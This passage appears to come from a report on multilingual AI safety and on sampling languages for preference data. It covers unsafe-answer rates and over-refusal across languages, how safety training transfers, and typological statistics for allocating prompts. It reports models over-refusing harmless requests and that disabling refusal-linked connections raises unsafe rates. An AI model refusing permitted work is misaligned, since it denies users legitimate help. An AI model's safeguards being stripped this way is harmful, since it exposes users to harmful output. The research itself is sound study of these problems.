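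Outright refusals explained most of the cost on the hardest prompts. On the other two sets, the two versions refused about equally often, and the loss came from answers with less practical detail, narrower coverage or more mistakes. A benchmark that only counts refusals would miss this. (The judge is again a possible weakness. Random errors pull a score towards 50%, so if the true costs are below that and the judge makes more errors outside English, the extra cost in other languages could look larger than it is.)

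Some refusals are also in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, the safest open model they tested, gave harmful answers no more than 2% of the time, but its refusals were almost always in English, whatever language the user had written in. A Latvian speaker who reads no English would not know why it had declined.

Over-refusal isn't inevitable. According to the summary of Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Yoon and colleagues deliberately chose tests that tend to trigger refusals, so Anthropic's tests may well have been easier.

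Preference data can help with this problem if it includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Comparisons in which the refusal always wins give the model no examples of when to answer.

### Ten languages from eight families

No evidence so far separates the effect of a language's family on safety from the effect of its resource level. Even MultiJail, which covers more language families than most safety tests, can't separate them.

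| Language | Family | Genus | Script | Resource level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Germanic | Latin | High |
| Italian | Indo-European | Romance | Latin | High |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | Chinese | High |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | Vietic | Latin | High |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | Semitic | Arabic | Medium |
| Korean | Koreanic | Korean | Hangul | Medium |
| Thai | Tai-Kadai | Kam-Tai | Thai | Medium |
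| Bengali | Indo-European | Indic | Bengali | Low |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Bantoid | Latin | Low |
| Javanese | Austronesian | Javanese | Latin | Low |

Seven of the eight language families have only one language each. If a model does badly in Swahili, the cause could be that Swahili has little data or that it is a Niger-Congo language, and there is no other Niger-Congo language to compare it with. Only Indo-European appears at more than one resource level, so the only way to separate the effect of resource level from that of family is to compare Bengali with English and Italian. But Bengali also differs from those two in script, genus and region. No medium-resource language can be compared with a language from the same family at another resource level.

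Neither explanation neatly fits the results that Miao and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B. The unsafe rate was 15% in English but 50% in Bengali, which belongs to the same language family. It was also higher in Korean (52%) than in Swahili (38%), although Korean has more data.

Six languages chosen as related pairs would be more informative than these ten. Indonesian and Javanese are both Austronesian, Arabic and Amharic are both Semitic, and Chinese and Burmese are both Sino-Tibetan. In each pair, the first language has much more data. If responses in the second language were less safe in all three pairs, language family could not explain the difference. If the two languages in each pair had similar rates of unsafe responses but the pairs differed from each other, family would be a better explanation than the amount of data.

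Other studies contain accidental comparisons of this kind, and they mostly suggest that the amount of data in a language matters more than its family. In Gaikwad's test, Hindi and Bengali together had 15 unsafe answers out of 150, as did Swahili and Yoruba, which belong to a different family. English, which belongs to the same family as Hindi and Bengali, had none out of 75. In Faruna's test, the model refused most often in Yoruba and least often in Igala, a close relative of Yoruba with about two million speakers and very little text online. Both tests are too small to prove much.

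The results from Krasnodębska and colleagues are stronger. Among Slavic languages, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 2% of prompts in Polish, 12% in Slovak, 13% in Czech and 34% in Slovenian. The rate in Latvian, a Baltic language, was 35%. Slovenian and Latvian have roughly two million speakers each, while Polish has about 40 million, so a shortage of text seems a better explanation than language family. The prompts covered the same kinds of crime in every language but weren't translations of each other, which could account for some of the variation.

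Yoon and colleagues' six languages come from six families, so their results can't show whether over-refusal runs in families.

### What training in one language does for others

Resource level could also determine how well safety training carries over. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites 2024 work by Shen and colleagues that linked safety failures to uneven language coverage in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. If so, safety examples added later can't do much in a language with little pre-training data. Faruna cites a finding from the same period that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful answers by about 45% in high-resource languages but by only 20% in low-resource ones.

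Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most detailed recent experiment. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them with direct preference optimisation on pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The high-resource languages were English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each group after training.

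| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, others | 70B, high-resource | 70B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on English alone. In the larger model, it cut the unsafe rate in the lower-resource languages from 69% to 9%, even though the training included no examples in those languages. That is still far above the 0.8% reached with all twelve languages, and the quantity of data probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Moving from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the number of pairs by six but lowered the rate only to 5.2%. Adding the other six languages lowered it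 to 0.8% while only doubling the number of pairs.

The smaller model, by contrast, did better on safety in the lower-resource languages after training in English alone than after training in all twelve languages. Part of this advantage may come from answering in the wrong language, because a refusal in English still counts as safe. After English-only training, the share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. But the balanced set also made the small model switch languages more often, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

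The team then trained the small model in one language at a time and tested it in all twelve. Their full results give little support to their conclusion that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Among the ten non-Baltic languages, the unsafe rate averaged 6.9% when the training and test languages belonged to the same genus and 7.0% when they didn't. The difference widens to about one percentage point after adjusting for the fact that some languages are better to train in and some are easier to protect.

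Results vary widely between language pairs. Training in Spanish left only 1.9% of Portuguese answers unsafe, as the paper's conclusion would predict. But training in French left 13.4% of answers unsafe in Italian, a close relative, and only 1.4% in Slovenian. Of the two Baltic languages, Lithuanian was the best training language for Latvian after English and French, but Latvian was one of the worst for Lithuanian.

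The choice of training language mattered much more than whether it was related to the language being tested. After training in English, an average of 2.7% of answers in the other eleven languages were unsafe, compared with 3.7% after training in French and 22.0% after training in Latvian. The average was 7.5% for high-resource training languages and 13.1% for the others. But Italian and Portuguese did no better than Slovak and Slovenian, so a language's resource level is only a rough guide to how well safety training in it transfers.

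This experiment can compare genera but not families or scripts, because all twelve languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. Miao and colleagues cover a wider range of languages. After direct preference optimisation, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate on MultiJail fell from 52% to 16% in Korean and from 50% to 23% in Bengali, but hardly changed in Swahili, at 37%. Swahili uses the same alphabet as English, so a shared script was evidently not enough for the safety training to transfer. But on another set of harmful prompts, the Swahili rate fell from 49% to 18%, so the failure depends on more than the language.

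They also traced connections between neurons that are active when a model refuses, and identified the ones that English shares with each of the other languages. Disabling these shared connections in Qwen3 8B raised the unsafe rate from 44% to 79%, while disabling an equal number of random ones left it at 44%. Models were also safer to begin with in languages that shared more connections with English. If safety training transfers through these connections, a language benefits when the model already processes harmful requests in it much as it does in English, whether or not the two languages are related.

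The training method can matter more than the choice of languages in the data. When Miao and colleagues retrained only the connections in Gemma 2 9B involved in refusals, less than 1% of its parameters, the model's average rate of unsafe responses on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 2.3%. Ordinary direct preference optimisation lowered it only to 11.5%.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that transfer similarly depends on how well the model already behaves in a language. Earlier work had reported that the refusal direction, the internal signal Oppong and colleagues studied in African languages, could control refusals in other languages almost perfectly. But that work included only one low-resource language, Yoruba, where transfer was limited. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one Qwen model. Directions from languages in which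 the model was at least partly safe worked broadly, while those from languages in which it was very unsafe did not work reliably in any language, including other unsafe ones. The similarity between two languages' directions only imperfectly predicted whether one would work in the other language, so comparing directions inside a model cannot replace testing its answers.

### Choosing strata for safety data

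For safety data, resource level is a better basis for strata than language family. Resource level is consistent with the differences among the Slavic languages and with the results of the larger Llama model. Relatedness between languages added almost nothing to transfer in the one experiment large enough to check. A developer could set quotas for high-, medium- and low-resource languages, then vary families and scripts within each level in case they matter in ways nobody has tested.

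Resource levels need a common definition. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish and Czech as low-resource, and Shah and colleagues put Hindi in their low-resource group. A developer who combined these labels could fill the low-resource quota with Polish, Czech and Hindi and have no data in Khmer or Igala. A better approach would be to measure how well the model understands each language and how often it gives harmful answers in it, then assign levels from those results. A language like Yoruba, which some models barely understand, should stay in the lowest level even if the measured rate of harmful answers is low.

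These strata work well for requests that people everywhere recognise as harmful, such as asking for help with a bank robbery, but they are a poor guide for questions whose best answer depends on local law or custom, such as how to divide an inheritance.

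## Correcting for relatedness when results are analysed

Developers have to set quotas before collecting data, but many already have results in whatever languages they could get. They can still correct for relatedness by keeping all the results and fitting a statistical model that treats related or neighbouring languages as partial repeats of each other.

### What twenty languages are worth

Suppose a developer tests a reward model in 20 languages, four from each of five families, and averages the scores. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores of two languages in the same family, and assume that languages in different families are uncorrelated. The effective sample size is then

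$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r},$$

where $n$ is the number of languages and $m$ the number per family. With $r = 0.6$ this is $20/2.8$, or about 7, so the average is only as precise as one from seven unrelated languages. If $r$ were 0 all 20 would count in full, and if it were 1 they would be worth five, one for each family.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. Four independent scores with variance $\sigma^2$ have an average with variance $\sigma^2/4$. If every pair has correlation $r$, that variance is $(1+3r)$ times as large, because averaging does not cancel out what relatives share.

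A family of $m$ languages therefore counts as $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent observations, which is never more than $1/r$. With $r = 0.6$, a second language from a family adds a quarter of an observation, and the whole family counts as fewer than 1.7 observations, however many of its languages the developer tests.

A plain average does worse when language families differ in size, as they do in real datasets. HelpSteer3-Preference has nine Indo-European languages and five languages from five other families. If $r$ is 0.6, the plain average of all 14 is only as precise as an average of 3.4 independent languages, while one Indo-European language plus the other five would be equivalent to 6. The eight extra languages reduce precision because they give one family nine-fourteenths of the weight. If the developer instead weights each family by the information it carries, the 14 languages are equivalent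 to about 6.6 independent ones, so the extra languages help slightly.

The 0.6 is only an example, and the true value depends on what the developer measures. It may be low for safety, because one Llama model's unsafe rate varied widely among the Slavic languages.

### Random effects for family and area

A random-effects model estimates the correlation from the data. For the score $y_i$ of language $i$, a simple version is

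$$y_i = \mu + \beta x_i + a_{\text{family}(i)} + b_{\text{area}(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the factor the developer wants to test, such as the amount of text available in the language, and $\beta$ is its effect. The term $a$ is a shift shared by a whole family, $b$ is a shift shared by an area, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains for the individual language. The model treats the family shifts as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates only its width, $\sigma_a$, so a hundred families need one parameter instead of a hundred. If we ignore areas, $r = \sigma_a^2/(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$.

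Jaeger, Graff and colleagues (2011) explained the method to typologists in *Mixed effect models for genetic and areal dependencies in linguistic typology*, while examining a much-publicised claim by Quentin Atkinson. Atkinson had found that languages have less varied sound systems the further they are from West Africa, and took this as a trace of early human migration. His data covered 504 languages, and one of his models had random effects for family, subfamily and genus.

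A random-effects model can use data from every language family in the sample, including those with only one language. Jaeger and colleagues point out that running Atkinson's analysis separately in each family would require at least 30 to 45 languages per family. Only three of the 109 families had that many, and 69 had just one.

Correcting for relatedness guards against Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across all the data disappears or reverses within groups. For example, reward models might score higher in languages with more text only because Indo-European languages have both more text and higher scores, even if extra text made no difference within any language family.

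But these random effects only move a whole family up or down, and assume that $\beta$ is the same in every family. The model can let $\beta$ vary too, but Jaeger and colleagues found that even 504 languages included too few well-covered families to show that Atkinson's effect would survive this. They rejected his evidence mainly because he had tried 2,560 possible starting points for the migration and reported the best, a search that often produces a "significant" effect where there is none. The result had passed their controls for both descent and contact, which cannot correct that kind of error.

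### A family tree and a map

The 2022 model by Guzmán Naranjo and Becker replaces all-or-nothing family labels with a full family tree, and areas with distances on a map. They used it to test whether languages that put the verb before the object use more prefixes, as the raw counts suggest. For each of 780 languages, they entered its word order, a five-step rating from strongly suffixing to strongly prefixing, its place in the Glottolog tree, and its latitude and longitude.

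They used the tree to compute a similarity for every pair of languages, based on how many branching points the two share. Slides from an earlier presentation, Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021), *Inclusive sampling and bias control in language typology*, give some of the values: 0.91 for Spanish and French, 0.83 for German and Dutch, 0.67 for German and Spanish, and 0 for unrelated languages. The model gives each language its own shift and forces the shifts of two languages to be alike in proportion to their similarity. The measure is crude because the tree records the order of splits but not how long ago they happened. German and Hindi-Urdu, for example, score 0.67, the same as German and Spanish.

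For contact, the model uses a Gaussian process, a method of fitting a smooth surface to scattered points. Two languages at distance $d$ have a covariance of

$$k(d) = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strong the geographical pattern is and $\rho$ how far it reaches. At a distance of $\rho$ the correlation is 0.61, at twice that distance 0.14, and at three times 0.01. The model estimates both numbers from the data. Each macroarea has its own surface, on the assumption that languages in different macroareas have had next to no contact.

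The model estimates a probability, with a range of uncertainty, for each step of the prefix scale under each word order, holding descent and location constant. The researchers then compared versions of the model by how well each predicted a language left out of the fitting. The table, from the slides, shows how far each version's score fell below the full model's. The scores are sums of log probabilities, so a shortfall of 221 over 778 languages means that the full model assigned the correct answer about a third more probability on average.

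| What the model includes | Shortfall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, distance and word order | 0 | – |
| Tree and distance | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Tree and word order | 15.9 | 6.1 |
| Family labels, distance and word order | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| Family labels, macroarea labels and word order | 55.7 | 10.5 |
| Family labels and word order | 55.9 | 10.7 |
| Distance and word order | 72.9 | 10.7 |
| Word order only | 221.1 | 14.5 |

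Adding macroarea labels to family labels improved the score by only 0.2, while adding distances improved it by about 40. Contact evidently acts over distances shorter than a continent. Claessens and colleagues found much the same for nations, where many false links remained after controlling for continent.

Family labels, though, closed three-quarters of the gap between the model with no controls and the full model, which is encouraging for a developer who has no statistician.

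Guzmán Naranjo and Becker conclude that word order seems to have no effect on prefixes once the controls are included. However, their table gives slight evidence of an effect, since leaving word order out made the predictions worse by 10.0, with a standard error of 5.8. It would be safer to say that their sample of 780 languages leaves the question open. The full model also doesn't predict especially well. It chose the right category for 50% of the left-out languages, compared with 49% for always guessing "strongly suffixing", although most of its wrong predictions were in an adjacent category.

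### How far the correction stretches

Two of the paper's stress tests are relevant to lopsided datasets. Adding ten extra copies of each of ten Indo-European languages hardly changed the full model's estimates, but adding a single language 1,000 times broke the model. The correction can therefore handle a moderate surplus from one family, provided that the dataset still covers languages from the rest of the world.

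In the other test, however, the estimates became very unstable with random subsets of 100 languages, a normal size for a typological study. The model was built to use all available languages, and it needs many of them to give stable estimates.

It also rests on assumptions that suit grammar better than preferences. The model places each language at a single point on the map, with English in England, and cannot represent the influence of French on Wolof. It also uses distance only as a proxy for contact. Graff (2025), in *Science Advances*, describes how much contact shapes languages as poorly understood, and proposes genetic mixing between populations as a more direct measure of contact. For chatbot users, shared television or a shared school system might be a better measure than distance or genetic mixing.

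With enough data, the approach produces firm results. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed universals of grammar, controlling for descent and geographic proximity, and found support for about a third.

### The 2025 exchange

If a model can correct for relatedness, careful sampling may be wasted effort. Becker and Guzmán Naranjo came close to saying this in a 2025 article in *Linguistic Typology*, published with a dozen commentaries. They reanalysed data from four published studies with their tree-and-distance method and argued that modelling controls bias more accurately than sampling does.

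Their best case concerned Dryer's work on the order of words in phrases like "those two good people". Dryer had corrected for kinship and contact by sampling, and for most orders the two methods gave similar frequencies. For the exact reverse of the English order, however, Dryer estimated 20% and they estimated 30%. That order is common in West Africa, mainland Southeast Asia and Melanesia, where languages are packed close together, and Dryer's method had discarded most of them for being too near each other. Dryer accepted this explanation, which is an example of how discarding data can introduce error.

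Another of the four cases is a reason not to trust models too much. Shcherbakova and colleagues used a family tree to test whether languages with more grammatical marking on nouns have less on verbs, and found no relationship across 244 languages. Becker and Guzmán Naranjo used the same data with a different model and found a weak positive relationship. A third case, on verb endings across Eurasia, showed that it may be impossible to separate the effects of descent and contact with a model. The tree alone predicted the endings as well as the tree and distances together, because the related languages were also neighbours.

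Miestamo and Sinnemäki agreed that models handle bias better, but replied that no model could make their imaginary sample of 190 Austronesian and ten Tupian languages representative. With $r = 0.6$ and the best possible weighting, the effective size of that sample would be about three independent languages. Even that figure overstates the sample's value, because weighting cannot make up for the missing African and Australian languages.

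Miestamo and Sinnemäki proposed drawing a variety sample first and modelling the dependence afterwards. In their reply, Becker and Guzmán Naranjo fully agreed. They said they had meant to argue only against probability samples, which exclude relatives on purpose, and pointed out that their 2022 paper had already asked for a sample covering many areas and families. Miestamo and Sinnemäki clearly won this point, and little of the dispute remains. Researchers no longer have to discard a language because the sample already includes a related one, such as another Romance language, but they still have to find languages from missing areas and families, such as Papuan languages.

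### When the average picks the wrong winner

The same reasoning applies to a table of model scores by language, which developers usually reduce to an average. *Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2023) describes a comparison of two methods across four languages. One method has the better average because it does better in three very similar Iberian languages, while the other does better in the remaining language, which is Indo-Iranian.

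| Language | Genus | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Romance | 80 | 74 |
| Portuguese | Romance | 81 | 75 |
| Galician | Romance | 79 | 73 |
| Hindi | Indic | 60 | 70 |
| Average of languages | | 75 | 73 |
| Average of genera | | 70 | 72 |

Averaging by genus reverses the result, but averaging by family would not, because all four languages are Indo-European. The reversal does not prove that B is better, since it depends on one language. A random-effects model with a term for genus would estimate a small difference with very wide uncertainty. This is the correct result, because the table shows that A is better in Iberian Romance but not which is better elsewhere.

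Pikuliak and Šimko also found a real case in a study by Rahimi and colleagues, which compared ways of training software to find names in text. The study covered 41 languages, more than half of them Germanic, Romance or Slavic. A method that learned from several other languages averaged 64.5, and one that used only a little data from the target language averaged 62.1. When Pikuliak and Šimko plotted the results on a map of grammatical similarity, they found that the first method's advantage was confined to a cluster of European languages. The non-European languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Tamil, did better with the second method. Pikuliak and Šimko say they picked the clearest example they could find, so most published averages are probably less misleading.

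Results also went against the winner in Greek, Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Macedonian, five languages in the European cluster that don't use the Latin alphabet. A model with terms only for family and area would have obscured this pattern by pulling the estimate for Russian towards those for Polish and Czech. Pikuliak and Šimko recommend that someone who knows the languages look at the individual results, and a developer should do this before choosing the model's terms.

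Miestamo and Sinnemäki's objection is more serious for scores than for grammar. A random-effects model predicts a missing family's scores by assuming that the family resembles a random draw from the families present. But families are missing from AI datasets largely because their languages have little text and few annotators, and models do badly in those languages for the same reason. Adjusting for kinship among the 20 convenient languages in the Bible-verse test, for example, could hardly have corrected multilingual BERT's inflated average. Adding the amount of text as a predictor would help, but the developer would have to extrapolate to languages with far less text than any in the table.

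### What preference datasets lack

Current preference datasets could not support these models, which need several families with at least two languages each to estimate how alike relatives are. All of Community Alignment's languages belong to one family, so a model cannot separate a family effect from the overall average. In HelpSteer3-Preference, only Indo-European has more than one language. Becker and Guzmán Naranjo concede in their reply that the family-tree method can do considerably worse than plain family labels when a sample has many isolates and small families. A dataset with one language per family has the same structure.

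The LMArena release comes closest in number of languages, with 126. But most of those languages have few votes, and visitors wrote their own prompts, so a difference between Polish and Vietnamese could come from differences in what people asked.

The number of languages needed may be lower than the typologists' tests suggest. A grammar supplies one rating per language, while a preference dataset can supply thousands of judgements, which makes each language's score more precise. That precision depends on having enough judgements in each language. If a reward model ranks 75% of HelpSteer3's roughly 170 Indonesian comparisons correctly, chance alone leaves that figure uncertain by 6 or 7 points either way. A statistical model fitted to a table of percentages would treat the Indonesian and English scores as equally reliable.

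It would be better to fit the model to individual judgements, with terms for the prompt, the annotator, the language, its genus and the annotator's country. Every row would then need identifiers for the prompt and the annotator, which are easy to record during collection but very hard to reconstruct later. Some prompts would also have to appear in every language. The country should be where the annotator lives, not a map location assigned to the language. To separate descent from contact, the dataset would also need related languages spoken far apart and unrelated languages spoken near each other, as in the Hungarian, Slovak and Finnish set.

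## Dividing a prompt budget among languages and cultures

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 prompts and has to decide how many to collect in each language. The design below is an invented example that combines methods from typology and survey statistics. No developer seems to have tried this combination.

### Universe, frame and candidates

The target population is everyone who might talk to a chatbot, in any language. The sampling frame includes only languages in which the developer can hire annotators and a model can write answers worth comparing. If every candidate response is garbled, annotators can only pick the least garbled one, which reveals little about their preferences. Before fixing the frame, the developer should ask fluent speakers to read a few dozen answers in each language, and should publish a list of the languages in which the answers are too poor to compare.

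In this example, eight languages from eight families pass: Mandarin, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili, Hausa, Turkish, Tamil and Finnish. Ethnologue's 2026 totals for the first seven include second-language speakers. Finnish is too small for Ethnologue's list of the largest languages, so its figure of 5.4 million covers native speakers in Europe.

### Four ways to divide 10,000 prompts

Three of the rules use one formula. If language $i$ has $s_i$ speakers and the budget is $N$ prompts, the language gets

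$$n_i = N\,\frac{s_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j s_j^{\,a}}.$$

An exponent $a$ of 1 makes the shares proportional to the number of speakers, 0 makes them equal, and 0.5 makes them proportional to the square root of the number of speakers.

The fourth rule uses the Diversity Value rather than speaker numbers, which gives more weight to families with more branches. In a Diversity Value sample of 900 languages based on Glottolog's classification, the eight families together get 432 places. Swahili's family, which Glottolog calls Atlantic-Congo, gets 126 of them, so Swahili gets 29% of the prompts.

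| Language | Speakers (millions) | Proportional | Square root | Equal | Genealogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1,183 | 4,985 | 2,996 | 1,250 | 1,643 |
| Spanish | 561 | 2,364 | 2,064 | 1,250 | 1,574 |
| Indonesian | 255 | 1,074 | 1,391 | 1,250 | 2,546 |
| Swahili | 95 | 400 | 849 | 1,250 | 2,917 |
| Hausa | 94 | 396 | 845 | 1,250 | 926 |
| Turkish | 94 | 396 | 845 | 1,250 | 93 |
| Tamil | 86 | 362 | 808 | 1,250 | 139 |
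| Finnish | 5.4 | 23 | 202 | 1,250 | 162 |

Mandarin gets half of the budget under the proportional rule and at least about 40% less under any other rule. Finnish gains the most from equal shares. If annotators judge each prompt once and split about evenly between two kinds of answer, the margin of error on that split is 20 percentage points either way with 23 prompts, 7 points with 202, and 3 points with 1,250.

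The proportional rule depends heavily on who counts as a speaker. Only about 4 million people speak Swahili as a first language, so counting native speakers alone would cut its share from 400 prompts to 22.

The genealogical rule gives Turkish and Tamil very little, although each has more than 80 million speakers, because their families have few branches. Its allocations also depend on the classification used. With Ethnologue's 2005 family trees, Mandarin would get 841 prompts instead of 1,643, and Indonesian 3,645 instead of 2,546. Above all, 2,917 Swahili prompts would provide no information about what Yoruba or Zulu speakers prefer. Developers should use the Diversity Value as typologists designed it, to decide how many languages to take from a family, not how many prompts to write in one language.

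Survey statisticians face a similar choice when they want figures both for a country and for each of its districts. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* notes that proportional allocation can leave a small area with fewer than two sampled people, too few for a direct estimate of the standard error. It also describes a compromise that mixes equal and proportional allocation. An even mix would give Finnish 636 prompts and Mandarin 3,117. According to Molefe (2022), earlier studies found that the theoretically best design sometimes assigns no sample to the smallest areas. A power rule with a well-chosen exponent does nearly as well and samples every area.

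There is also a direct argument for an exponent of 0.5. Suppose every speaker counts the same, and each cares about how accurately the dataset measures preferences in their own language. If preferences vary equally within every language, the variance of a language's estimate is proportional to $1/n_i$, and the developer should minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

The average variance is lowest when moving a prompt from one language to another brings no gain. That requires $s_i/n_i^2$ to be the same for every language, which makes $n_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{s_i}$. For these eight languages, the average variance is 31% lower under the square-root rule than under the proportional and equal rules, which always tie on this measure. The proportional rule is still better for estimating a single average over all speakers. A developer who wants the model to adapt to each language has more reason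 to use the square-root rule, so the rest of the example uses it.

### Two countries and two kinds of prompt

Spanish has 2,064 prompts to divide between Mexico and Spain, which are on different continents and differ in income. Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025) gives Mexico 130.0 million native speakers and Spain 47.3 million. The square-root rule assigns 1,288 prompts to Mexico and 776 to Spain, compared with 1,514 and 550 under the proportional rule. The two countries together have only 39% of the native speakers in Spanish-speaking countries. Colombia has more than Spain, at 52.1 million, and Argentina has nearly as many, at 46.9 million, so neither Mexico nor Spain is an obvious choice.

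The developer should fix each language's total before dividing it. If Mexico and Spain entered the square-root formula as separate groups, Spanish would get 2,630 prompts instead of 2,064, and the other languages would get fewer. With equal shares, Spanish would get 2,222 instead of 1,250. Only the proportional rule gives a language the same total no matter how many groups the developer divides it into.

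Half of each group's share goes to prompts that local people write, and half to prompts that translators adapt from a shared list. This even split is arbitrary. Mexico gets 644 local prompts and Spain gets 388, and each country's set is written separately. Finnish gets the first 101 prompts on the shared list. The other groups start with the same 101 and continue down the list as far as their shares allow.

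The developer can then compare all nine groups on those 101 prompts. With one judgement per prompt, each group's result would be accurate only to within about 10 points, so several people should judge each prompt. A budget counted in prompts does not include the cost of those extra judgements. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee every language at least 500 prompts, which would take only about 90 from Mandarin and raise the number of prompts shared by every language to 250.

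### Weighting the results

Over-sampling a small language distorts the overall average unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose 40% of Mandarin speakers and 80% of Finnish speakers prefer blunt answers, and the developer collects 1,250 judgements in each language. The unweighted average is 60%, but Mandarin has 219 times as many speakers, so the average across all speakers is about 40%.

Weighting each judgement by the inverse of the person's chance of selection corrects this. Each Finnish judgement then represents 4,320 speakers (5.4 million divided by 1,250), and each Mandarin judgement represents 946,400. The weighted average is 40.2%, the correct figure for the two groups combined.

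Weighting works only if the annotators resemble a random sample of each language's speakers. If the developer recruits mainly young city-dwellers, the weights will scale up their opinions as if they represented all speakers of the language.

Unequal weights cost precision because a few heavily weighted judgements dominate the average. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* gives the usual measure of this cost, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

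$$\text{deff} = 1 + CV^2(w) = 1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(w_k-\bar{w})^2}{\bar{w}^2}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of judgement $k$, and $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The result, called the design effect, is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the average. The effective sample size is the number of judgements divided by the design effect.

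If each language gets an equal share of the prompts, the weights, scaled to average 1, range from 3.99 for Mandarin to 0.02 for Finnish. Their squared coefficient of variation ($CV^2$) is 1.58, so the design effect is 2.58, and 10,000 judgements give about the same precision as 3,900 equally weighted ones.

| Rule | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00 | 10,000 |
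| Square root | 1.26 | about 8,000 |
| Genealogical | 2.20 | about 4,500 |
| Equal | 2.58 | about 3,900 |

Dividing Spanish between two countries raises the square-root figure slightly, to 1.27. The developer gives up about a fifth of the precision of the overall average and gets nearly nine times as many Finnish prompts as under the proportional rule. The formula assumes equal variance in every group, according to the documentation of *deffK*, a program for the calculation. If Mandarin speakers disagreed with each other much more than Finnish speakers do, the true loss of precision would be different.

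*Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, lists clustering as well as weights among the components of the design effect. In preference data, clustering arises when one annotator judges many prompts. If each annotator judges 50 prompts and any two of those judgements have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a further factor of $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$. The effective sample size under the square-root rule then falls from about 8,000 to 2,300. With ten prompts per annotator, it would be about 5,500. Hiring more people for shorter sessions could therefore improve precision more than changing the allocation rule would.

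The developer can decide after collection whether to apply the weights in training, which is a good reason to over-sample small languages. A developer who has 1,250 Finnish comparisons can easily ignore their low weights, but raising the weights on only 23 would mostly teach the model the opinions of a few Finns.

### Finding a ninth language

The distance framework can also be used to identify which language to add next. Ploeger and colleagues used MaxSum to find, for each of five existing datasets, the language with the largest total grammatical distance from those already included. For the question-answering set TyDiQA, MaxSum selected Movima, from Bolivia, which raised the set's entropy (how evenly its languages divide on grammatical questions) from 0.627 to 0.693. For the human-annotated part of the Aya Evaluation Suite, it selected Yele, from an island off New Guinea. FLoRes-200 already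 covers 195 languages, so adding Tariana raised its entropy only from 0.717 to 0.721.

The best language to add is often impractical, but a more practical one can be almost as good. Ploeger and colleagues limited the candidates for Universal Dependencies, a grammar dataset, to 17 languages that people had offered to annotate. The method then selected Seri, a language isolate spoken in Mexico, instead of Tariana. Adding Seri raised entropy from 0.681 to 0.685, while Tariana would have raised it to 0.687.

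For preference data, the distance between the places where annotators live may matter more than grammar. Suppose the developer could add Japanese, Amharic or Quechua to the eight languages. MaxMin uses the distance from each candidate to its nearest neighbour in the sample. Tokyo is about 2,100 kilometres from Beijing, and Addis Ababa is about 1,750 from Dar es Salaam. Cusco, in Peru, is about 4,700 from Mexico City, so the method selects Quechua. Quechua would also be the dataset's first language indigenous to the Americas.

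Distance can't show whether Quechua speakers want such a dataset or would benefit from it. Ploeger and colleagues say that developers should consider speakers' needs and involve speakers in the work.

### Whom the sample should serve

The proportional rule is fair in the simplest sense, because every speaker has the same chance of selection. Its defenders can also argue that a model can use data from large languages to do better in small ones. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested this with news classification in 16 African languages. With 25 labelled examples in a language, adding the other languages' data raised the average score by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain fell to 0.09 with 100 examples, 0.03 with 400 and 0.004 with 800. With 800 examples, the extra data helped only 6 of the 16 languages.

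With 23 prompts, Finnish would be in the range where borrowing from other languages helped most. But whether a text is about sport doesn't depend on its language, while Mandarin speakers' preferences may be wrong for Finns. The classifier was also much simpler than a reward model, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how many comparisons a language needs. They do suggest that a language's own data is useful partly because it corrects what was borrowed from other languages.

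Equal shares treat each language as a community with its own claim to the budget. They also suit a developer who wants to compare languages. *Stratified Sampling* notes that equal samples help to measure each group with the same precision. But each Finnish speaker then has 219 times the influence of each Mandarin speaker. A group's share also depends heavily on how languages are counted. Hindi and Urdu speakers largely understand each other in conversation, yet counting Hindi and Urdu as two languages instead of one would double their combined share.

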